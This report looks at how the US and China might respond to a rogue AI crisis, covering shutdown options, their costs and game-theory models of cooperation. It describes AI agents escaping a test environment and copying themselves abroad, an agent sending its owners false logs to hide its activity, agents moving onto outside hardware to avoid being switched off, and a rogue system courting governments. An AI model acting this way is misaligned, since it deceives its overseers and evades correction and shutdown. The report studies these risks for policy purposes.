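# US-China rivalry and distrust in a crisis over advanced AI

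## What kind of AI crisis would involve both the United States and China?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). They depend on many of the same networks, cloud services and financial systems, so some failures of advanced AI would harm both countries at once. Measures strong enough to stop such a failure could also seriously damage both countries, and one government might have to ask the other to accept that damage within hours, even though they trust each other very little.

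In one hypothetical crisis, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little human supervision) escape from an American company's test environment and copy themselves onto servers in some thirty countries. They break into new machines faster than security teams can clean the old ones. American officials conclude that they can only slow the spread by disconnecting part of the internet for several days, including routes into China and several large Chinese data centres. They ask Beijing to help and want an answer by the evening. Chinese officials know which banks and hospitals depend on those connections. They have no independent proof that the agents are out of anyone's control, only an American request to switch off Chinese computers. A Chinese system could just as well escape and lead Beijing to ask for American cloud companies' computers to be switched off, and Washington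 would have much the same reasons to hesitate.

The crisis considered here is a *loss of control*, in which an AI system operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. A *rogue AI* is such a system, whether or not it is malicious or conscious. *Shared infrastructure* means the systems both countries depend on, such as internet routing, undersea cables, cloud computing and finance. A *joint response* is a measure against a rogue AI that both governments agree to take and that requires some sacrifice from each.

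Who can stop rogue AI agents depends on what they run on. If the agents use a *frontier model* (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) that one company serves from its own data centres, that company can probably cut them off. The developer of an *open-weight model* has published its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and no one can recall it. If the agents run on open or stolen weights, the main remaining way to stop them is through their *compute* (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), which may be in the other country.

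Researchers disagree about where loss of control over AI begins. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could reveal such events, an AI policy practitioner calls the concept "poorly defined to date". Read literally, it covers a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts only cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. The stricter definition suits a crisis between governments, since a government would not ask a rival to shut down data centres over a minor chatbot failure. The "extremely costly" cases matter most here, because a joint response only makes sense while control can still be regained.

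A crisis could also develop slowly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or misplaced trust, from active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes human oversight. Passive loss of control may eventually be just as serious, but no one has to respond to it by evening. The invented case involves active loss of control, and its severity would depend largely on what the agents can access. Unlike a customer-service chatbot, an agent with access to cloud infrastructure can create new computing resources for itself, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

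### Three crises that can look alike

In the first hours of a crisis, officials would mostly see symptoms, such as intrusions from foreign servers, failing services and a rival's data centres running at full capacity. A rogue AI could produce all of these, but so could a state attack carried out with AI or a rival's sudden push for a decisive lead.

If the cause is a rogue AI, nobody ordered the damage and both governments want it to end. Quickly exchanging technical information, such as which model the agents run on, where the copies are and what slows them down, matters more than assigning blame. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the US broadcaster VOA that the two countries would probably concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy. He gave the example of a hospital that has to close because an AI system accidentally attacked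 its computers.

A state attack calls for nearly the opposite behaviour. The victim needs to find out who is responsible, defend its systems and decide whether to retaliate, and it would be foolish to tell the attacker which defences are failing. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, made this distinction between accidents and deliberate attacks in the same VOA report, and added that an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. But each side would have to convince the other whether an incident was an accident or an attack. In July 2026 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, an American company. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in a November essay that if such agents had instead entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could have assured the other that no deliberate attack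 was under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the passage.

In the third kind of crisis, one government comes to believe that the other is about to gain an irreversible lead in AI, even though no system has malfunctioned. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states with this kind of fear have started preventive wars. They doubt that it would happen here, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they worry that a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see the other side's AI rapidly improving itself. Evidence of what the system can do, and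 limits that each side can check, help to reassure both governments. Cutting cables or data centres would be about the worst move, because it would look like the start of the attack that the other side fears.

A request to shut down data centres could therefore be an attempt to contain a rogue AI inside them or to sabotage a rival, depending on which crisis is under way. The three crises can also overlap. A government could launch an AI-driven attack and then lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues also cite a scenario from the researcher Lukas Gloor, in which a rogue system sends copies of its own code to foreign governments and promises to help them achieve world domination. If a government accepted, it would turn a loss of control into a contest for the lead.

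### What the two governments say they want

In public statements, American politicians and OpenAI have put winning in AI first. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance argued that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military and intelligence services. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the speech and OpenAI's submission to the US government that year, which described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

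By November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was calling for the United States and China to guard against shared risks while they went on competing for supremacy. He said in New York that they should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides will discuss these risks in a new dialogue on "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. They have also agreed to set up a warning channel for serious incidents.

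Chinese statements put coordination first. In 2025 China published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to classifying and countering AI risks. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the words of the state news agency Xinhua, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Days earlier, at the New York dinner where Bessent spoke, Ambassador Xie Feng also asked both sides to make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences properly, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Chinese-language broadcaster Phoenix.

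The two governments sound fairly close on the risks of AI, but not on rules for it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Trump, at the same Shenzhen gathering, said AI was almost entirely a good thing that needed care, and that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of it. One shouldn't read too much into either leader's tone, because the country that is behind gives up little by calling for coordination, and a refusal of global rules still leaves room for a narrow deal between the two governments.

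US officials have publicly given reasons for treating Chinese progress in AI as a security matter. On his return from Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi and Xie name no American threat in their reported remarks, so Beijing's reasons have to be inferred, which isn't hard. The US administration's declared goal is "global AI dominance", and it limits the chips that China may buy. A Chinese planner who took that goal at face value would have to ask how the United States intended to use its dominance.

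### Is there a race?

Much American writing treats the rivalry as a race to superintelligence. The strongest argument for this view is that the winner could eventually disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and forbid them to build AI of their own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument under the name "dominance doctrine", without endorsing it. In this account, once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the speed of human researchers no longer limits progress. The country with the better systems then improves faster, and even a small gap widens at an accelerating rate. The leader uses its systems to develop cyberweapons that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, and drones in enormous numbers. If there is a fair chance that this is right, each government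 has reason to race whether or not the other has started.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of this view in the United States, also argues that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to make its systems safe, which it could not do if its rival were level with it. There is also some evidence of intent on the Chinese side. Alibaba's chief executive has named artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, as the company's primary objective. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

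Some evidence suggests the two countries are not racing. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that "US-associated actors" built and promoted almost all of the race story, and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in light regulation. The US government had also loosened its chip controls several times, which is hard to reconcile with a race for survival.

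That last point has weakened because the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026. The point about China's public conduct is also limited, hence the qualifier "at least in public", since China would also be silent about a secret programme. Still, Alibaba's corporate ambition is far from a national drive for superintelligence, and the burden of proof is on those who claim that such a drive exists.

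Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a race. Few deny that the two countries compete over chips, models and markets. It is less clear that both governments are trying to reach superintelligence first. On the public evidence, that is unproven for China and only partly true of the United States. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, sets that question aside. He thinks racing would not be worthwhile, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI is improving itself by then. Which of them is right depends on whether AI starts to speed up its own development, and past performance gaps can't settle that.

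The belief that the United States and China are in an AI race may be enough to cause a crisis, even if they are not. A government that thinks it is in a race will see a shutdown request as an attempt to gain an advantage. Rendall and colleagues warn that this belief could also become true if China comes to feel that it has to race.

### How likely is a severe loss of control?

Nobody has a good estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Several 2026 papers still rely on a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites these figures. Its own respondents, a self-selected audience at a Harvard event,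 averaged 50.5% before the event started.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about a less severe outcome over a shorter period. The experts answered anonymously in late 2025, over three rounds in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Assuming no new safeguards, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6% from competitive dynamics. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. "Dangerous capabilities" includes misuse by people as well as systems acting on their own, so the 21.5% is not an estimate for loss of control alone.

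Individual estimates vary much more. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two from people who have worked at the leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In an earlier forecasting tournament, which Saeri and colleagues mention, the estimated risk of extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%.

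Some of that spread comes from how the questions are worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example in which researchers' median date for machines taking over human work moved by more than 69 years when the survey asked about "full automation of labor" instead of machines able to do most jobs. Surveys may also over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models, most of which gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Those answers probably reflect what people have written on the subject more than the risk itself.

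The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no probability for loss of control and calls its likelihood and timing uncertain. The report, published in February, months before the Hugging Face break-in, judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of it, because an AI would have to combine several abilities over long periods in the real world. None of these sources estimates the likelihood of the event that would concern both Washington and Beijing, a loss of control that crosses borders and does great damage but can still be stopped. Such an event requires neither superintelligence nor a threat to human survival, so the extinction estimates are a poor guide to its likelihood.

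## What would an emergency response destroy, and who would bear the damage?

The damage from an emergency response depends mostly on where the rogue AI is running. If every copy runs in its developer's own data centres, stopping it may leave that company's customers without service for a few weeks. Once copies run on machines in dozens of countries, any measure that reaches all of them also affects hospitals, banks and power stations that have nothing to do with AI. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of the damage each could do at its worst.

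| Measure | Who has to act or agree | Who suffers | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model | The developer, by choice or on its government's orders | The model's users, at home and abroad | Yes, within days or weeks |
| Isolating a data centre | The operator and its network providers, or a court | Every customer with computers in the building | Mostly |
| Cutting regional power | Utilities, grid operators and the local authorities | Everyone in the area, above all people who rely on medical equipment | The power comes back, but some of the harm is permanent |
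| Disconnecting networks | Companies and governments in many countries | Anyone who pays, trades, works or gets treatment through the internet | Connections return quickly, lost business slowly |
| Releasing AI tools to hunt the rogue AI | In practice, only the government that releases them | Owners of the machines the tools enter, anywhere | Doubtful, since copies may survive |
| Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | Only the government that launches it | Everyone beneath it, and many more if another state retaliates | No |

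The middle measures need more and more people to agree. The last two are the hardest to reverse, yet a frightened government could start either one by itself.

### Withdrawing a model

A government has already forced frontier models offline, although no system had escaped. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The Russian technology site The Geek reported in *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no quick way to check the nationality of millions of users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

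The damage was modest. Anthropic's other models kept running, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*. But the American order also took the models away from people outside the United States. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the order had affected customers in both countries and brought up technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

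Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it because the law left it no choice. The US government could make an American company act within hours without sharing its evidence. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has this power over the other, so it is very hard to get an equally fast response when the computers are in the other country.

Withdrawal also works only while the developer controls every copy, so it can't be used for open-weight models. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, described how an agent could arrange to run on an outside provider's hardware. Its developer could then no longer turn it off, and the people paying for the hardware might not know it was there.

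### Data centres and regional power

If the developer can't stop the system, the next person to turn to is the data centre's operator. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out six possible responses inside the United States, in order of escalation. The first three are monitoring, voluntary disconnection and shutting down the model itself. In the fourth, the data centre's operator closes the facility. In the fifth, the authorities compel network companies to disconnect it, and in the sixth, they cut its electricity. The paper calls this last step the costliest and least precise.

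A regional power cut might also fail to stop the AI. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power, so a cut could leave homes and small clinics in the dark while the target kept running. The authorities would first have to find the target. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the sites that could host a rogue AI are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could have produced it.

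Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that look like consulting fees. It sends its owners false logs, so their monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version. This scenario falls short of the end of civilisation, when officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the power fast enough, even if officials knew which building to target. A court order against the firms involved is more realistic, but it would take time.

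The paper covers only domestic American authority, but its finding also matters for a crisis between governments. Suppose Beijing asked Washington to shut down an American data centre from which AI agents were attacking Chinese hospitals. The president could agree at once and still be unable to get it shut down by evening. Chinese officials would see only that the computers were still running, and might well conclude that the Americans had never meant to help. Chinese authorities probably face fewer legal obstacles, but they would have the same trouble finding the right machines and dealing with backup generators.

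Colgan and colleagues caution that all of these local measures are unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Officials would then start to consider acting on the network.

### Disconnecting networks

The most detailed public study of the extreme options is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND. It examines three measures: a global internet shutdown, specialised AI tools and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer chose them because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He excludes local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

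The paper assumes that the rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will. It also assumes that someone has already established that the AI poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger to people and to the survival of the US government. The second assumption leaves out the hardest part of a US-China crisis, because the two governments would probably still be arguing about whether the danger was real. The paper is best read as a study of what the measures could achieve if everybody in Washington were already convinced of the danger.

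No state could switch off the internet alone. Networks pass traffic to one another at more than 1,000 active exchange points around the world, and more than 600 undersea cables are in service or planned. Physically disconnecting all of this would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous agreement among governments. Large technology companies also own private links that bypass the public exchange points, and satellites provide further routes. The cooperation of the biggest network companies would matter most, and most of them are probably based outside the United States.

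The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, looks more centralised. Twelve organisations operate the root servers at its top level. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington has far more influence over the system than Beijing does. Vermeer thinks this might make it the more tractable target. But hosting nine of the headquarters doesn't by itself give Washington control over those organisations, let alone over the nearly 2,000 copies of the servers around the world.

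It's also doubtful that losing the address book would hurt the AI much. People need website names because they can't remember long numbers, but software can use the numbers directly. After about a day, most people would struggle to reach ordinary websites, while a capable rogue AI might carry on. The same objection applies in a weaker form to every kind of network shutdown Vermeer considers. Each might slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to work together, but none would remove it from the machines it already occupied. Engineers would have to do that separately and organise the work without the internet.

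Governments can cut off their own populations from the internet. A press release from the telecoms company Vodafone cites a count of at least 313 deliberate internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. A joint US-China response could build on this authority, and China has more practice than most countries at separating its network from the outside world. But much of the equipment is in third countries. Brazil, Germany or Japan could refuse a plan that Washington and Beijing had both accepted, and if it went ahead they would bear part of the damage without having taken part in the negotiations.

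### What a network shutdown costs

Iran's internet shutdowns offer the best recent measure of the damage. The government cut access in January 2026 during mass protests and again after the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February. The second shutdown lasted nearly 90 days, according to Shafaq News' *Iran restores internet access after months of restrictions*. Afshin Kolahi of the Iran Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day, and total losses at close to $80 million a day including indirect effects. Mesazhi's *Ministri iranian* (2026) reported that Iran's communications minister had put losses at $34.5 million a day in January, similar to Kolahi's estimate of direct losses. At Kolahi's higher figure, 90 days of losses would total about $7 billion.

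Even a government at war found this hard to bear. In the seventh week, Iran began selling limited access to approved businesses. In *Iran restores limited internet connectivity in rare move to stem war losses*, Prinsloo, Solon and Newman interpret this as an attempt to contain the economic damage. Most of the country's 90 million people stayed offline. When general access returned in late May, connectivity recovered to about 86% of its earlier level but traffic only to about 40%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026). Some people who had made a living online had lost their whole income and moved to other work, and restoring access could not give small businesses back the customers they had lost.

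Regional internet shutdowns are closer to what a targeted response might look like, and Russia has had more of them than any other country. Holod's *Россия стала мировым чемпионом по отключениям интернета* (2026) reports that Top10VPN, a website that reviews tools for getting round blocks, estimated Russia's losses for 2025 at nearly $12 billion. The estimate counts more than 37,000 hours offline, over four times the length of a year, because it adds up simultaneous outages in different regions. It gives a sense of scale, but dividing the losses by the hours would not give a reliable hourly cost.

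Such cases are a poor guide to what a US-China shutdown would cost. Many of the published figures come from models that multiply the size of an economy by its assumed dependence on the internet. Context's *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) gives Top10VPN's estimate for Iran as $37.4 million a day. A calculator run by the monitoring group NetBlocks produces the same number, so the two are probably not independent. Estimates for Pakistan vary about twelvefold depending on the method. Al Jazeera's *24 ساعة بلا إنترنت.. كيف يشل انقطاع الشبكة اقتصاد الدول؟* gives the calculator's figure of $53.2 million a day and a Pakistani research institute's figure of about $4.5 million, or 0.57% of a day's national output.

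The United States and China together produce around $50 trillion a year, or about $137 billion a day. If a full shutdown cost them the same share of output as in the Pakistani estimates, they would lose roughly $0.8 billion a day under the lower estimate and $9 billion a day under the higher one.

The real cost of a full shutdown of both countries would more likely be above that range than below it. When Iran went offline, banks, suppliers and cloud services in the rest of the world kept working, and some Iranian officials and businesses kept their access. Richer economies also run more of their essential services through a few computing providers. In 2024 one faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, even though nobody had cut any connections. But a two-day response would do much less harm than a three-month one, since people can postpone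 many purchases. None of the estimates includes a monetary value for deaths.

These sums matter when a government decides whether the danger justifies the measure. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a network of malicious AI agents could cause billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI became more powerful without guardrails. A full shutdown of both countries could cost that much within days. It would not be worth it for a danger of that size, and a government might refuse it for that reason alone. The case for disconnection depends on evidence that the AI would otherwise cause far more damage than the shutdown.

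### AI tools that hunt the rogue AI

Instead of shutting down the machines, a government could release software to fight the rogue AI on them. Vermeer considers two versions. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options and would do less damage to infrastructure, but neither exists in the form he describes.

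Both would have to break into computers and establish themselves there, including computers whose owners had never heard of the crisis. If Washington released one, it would soon be running on Chinese machines, and a Chinese security team would struggle to tell it from the program it was chasing. The victims could include anyone whose computer slowed down or failed because two programs were competing for control of it.

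A hunter AI that has to respect limits may lose to a rogue AI that has none, but removing those limits could create a second rogue AI. Vermeer suggests that a hunter with whole data centres might make up for its restrictions, because the rogue AI would have to scrounge for computing power. That assumes more computing power reliably brings more capability, which is plausible but untested in a contest of this kind.

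Vermeer lists a built-in off switch for the digital vermin as desirable but perhaps optional, since the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. That makes sense technically, but the lack of a switch would be almost reason enough for a foreign government to refuse, because the switch is the only assurance that the tool will leave its networks when the crisis is over.

### Nuclear electromagnetic pulse

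The last option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids on the ground. It appeals to planners because one country could act quickly and affect a very wide area. Vermeer gives figures for how many weapons that would take.

The pulse from a single detonation exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of South Korea. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations. That area is somewhat smaller than China and the mainland United States combined. Vermeer offers the number as an extreme illustration, and fewer detonations would be enough if a weaker pulse sufficed or if the targets were a few known sites. He estimates 50 to 100 for the mainland United States alone.

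He then lists four conditions that would all have to hold. The pulse would have to damage the right equipment, which nobody can know without trying it. Buildings weaken the pulse, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, so the attack might wreck the power grid and leave many of the AI's computers intact. The country would need enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back, which depends on the electricity and communications they would lose. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate, even though the attack would look exactly like a first strike. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold and concludes that the option may not be viable. If anything, that conclusion is generous, because officials who know which sites to hit have less destructive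 ways to do it, and those who don't would need so many detonations that the plan becomes absurd.

Vermeer concludes from the three options that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Vermeer also concludes that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, because action by one country at short notice is risky and probably insufficient, and that preventing such an event matters most, because no good remedy exists.

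Vermeer's first conclusion is well supported for the very capable AI he has in mind, which could find new routes through a damaged network and survive without human maintenance. It applies less to a cruder system of the kind Colgan and colleagues describe, which a data centre operator might stop if someone found it in time. The second conclusion is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Vermeer shows that acting alone would probably fail, and infers that coordinated local and national action would be more likely to work. It is also unclear whether governments could agree on such action during a crisis, and their agreement would have to cover who loses electricity, network connections and income, and for how long.

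## Why might a government refuse to join when the danger is shared?

Even if a rogue AI threatened both countries equally, one of them might refuse to help stop it. Each government would compare the outcomes of joining and holding back, and those outcomes depend on what the other government does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can describe a joint shutdown in three ways, each with a different reason why a government might refuse.

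### Three versions of the same shutdown

Suppose both governments are deciding whether to switch off a set of data centres at the same moment.

Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the *prisoner's dilemma* in 1950. The police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent. A joint shutdown to stop a rogue AI has the same form if each government would rather keep its data centres running while its rival's are off, for example to gain a lasting lead in AI, than have the joint shutdown succeed. Both governments then leave their computers on and the rogue AI survives. Promises don't help, because each side would still gain by breaking them.

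In the *assurance game*, or stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag, provided the other will stay and help. A joint shutdown is an assurance game if stopping the AI takes both countries and neither would profit if the other shut down alone. A government in this position wants to take part and refuses only because it doubts that the other will.

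*Free-riding* means benefiting from someone else's effort without contributing. If an American shutdown were enough to stop the AI, China could keep its own data centres running and be just as safe, and vice versa. If either country could stop the AI alone, each might wait for the other to do it, which game theorists call a game of chicken.

The table gives invented payoffs for one government, with zero for the case where nobody acts.

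| Game | Both act | Only the other acts | Neither acts | Only this government acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Assurance game | 20 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Free-riding (chicken) | 20 | 30 | 0 | 5 |

The most important factor is how much a government gets when only the other acts. If that is more than the 20 it gets from acting together, it will refuse even a partner it trusts completely. If it is less, enough trust can persuade it to join. The two governments would therefore need to know whether the AI would survive if only one country shut down, and whether the country that stayed online would gain a lead worth having, since a lead is worth much less to a country whose hospitals are still under attack.

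Scholars of international relations usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, according to the book review *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2006). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) does so for AI. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with a weight for how intense the rivalry is. Under this definition, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so it can't show whether a shared danger would change the result. The paper's more useful point is that defeat by a rival looks immediate, while harm from AI that doesn't do what its makers intended lies in the future. That contrast would weaken once a rogue AI was doing visible damage, though a government that had only heard about damage in the other country might still worry more about its rival.

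### How much trust would it take?

A simple formula shows how the different reasons for refusing combine. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from either government. A government accepts a joint shutdown if

q × s × r × L > C + (1 − r) × D

where:

- q is the chance that the danger is real
- s is the chance that joint action works
- r is the chance that the partner does its part
- L is the loss that successful action would avoid
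- C is the damage the government does to itself by taking part
- D is the extra loss if it turns out to have acted alone.

The left side is the expected benefit. The right side is the certain cost plus the expected cost of a partner who doesn't follow through. Solving for r gives the lowest level of trust at which the government is willing to join:

r* = (C + D) / (q × s × L + D)

Let L be 100, q 0.6, s 0.5, C 10 and D 20. With a fully reliable partner, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100, or 30, so the government gains 20 after subtracting its own cost of 10. If the partner does nothing, the government loses 30. These are the assurance-game payoffs in the table. The government breaks even on average when r is 0.60, so it joins only if it thinks the partner is more than 60% likely to do its part.

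If new evidence halves q to 0.3, the trust needed, r*, rises to 0.86. If q stays at 0.6 but the damage the government expects to itself from joining doubles to 20, r* is 0.80. If both happen, r* is 1.14, which no partner can reach because a probability can't exceed 1. The government then refuses even a partner it trusts completely, because it expects joining to prevent a loss of 15 but cause it damage of 20. No amount of trust is enough when the loss it expects to avoid, q × s × L, is smaller than the damage to itself, C.

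Refusal therefore isn't always a sign of bad faith. Vermeer doubts whether existing tools could stop a rogue AI that has spread around the world, so s could be low. If a joint shutdown had only a one-in-ten chance of working, the expected benefit in this example would be 6, less than the cost of 10. Even two governments that trusted each other perfectly would be right to refuse and look for something better.

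Even an honest partner can have a low r, because the legal obstacles that Colgan and colleagues found could keep a sincere American president from carrying out a shutdown in time. The two governments would also assign their own values to C and D, because their countries depend on different technology.

The formula treats a certain loss of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as equally bad, but a frightened government may care much more about the worst case. It also leaves out any advantage from staying online while the partner shuts down. In this example, an advantage worth more than 20 would turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, and r would no longer matter.

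### When one country's action is enough

The formula assumes that if either government refuses, the danger remains uncontained. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives good reasons to think this is often true. A few specialised chips can run a frontier model that may have taken 10,000 or more to train. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a state might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy. If one country refused, copies on its machines could keep running and later spread back to the country that had deleted its own.

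The assumption that stopping the AI takes both countries fails when the agents depend on a model that one company serves from its own data centres. One country may then be able to stop them alone, and the other benefits without acting. The problem is milder when one country's action might be enough but is not certain to be. If the partner acting alone has a one-in-five chance of stopping the AI, compared with one in two for joint action, joining adds less to the chance of success, and the trust the government needs to join rises from 0.60 to 0.79. If the partner alone has better than a one-in-three chance, the government refuses however much it trusts the partner.

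A government that might succeed alone needs to trust its partner much less. If it had the same one-in-two chance of stopping the AI alone, its expected benefit of 30 would just equal its losses from acting, even if the partner did nothing. If the extra loss for acting alone were 15 instead of 20, it would come out 5 ahead, as in the free-riding row of the table. It would act if it had to, but it would rather the other country did. During an outbreak that spreads by the hour, if each side waited a few hours for the other to act, the harm could be severe.

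Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that compete to build AI. The risk of a disaster that would ruin both depends on how far the more advanced firm has got ahead of safety research. When both firms follow the cautious strategy the paper studies, the leader eventually pauses, while the other firm keeps going at full speed until it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a country that thought it was ahead could find a shutdown hard to accept, because it would have to expect its rival to use the pause to catch up.

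### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries deciding how fast to develop AGI. It doesn't cover emergency shutdowns, but the countries in its model face a similar choice between holding back, which works only if both do it, and going ahead to gain an advantage.

In this model, each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risk. One country is certain to reach AGI first. The winner receives a payoff A. The other country still receives a smaller payoff B, because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both suffer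 harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone therefore raises its expected winnings by (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game with the same two stable outcomes as the stag hunt. Either both stay cautious or both accelerate, and both do better if both stay cautious.

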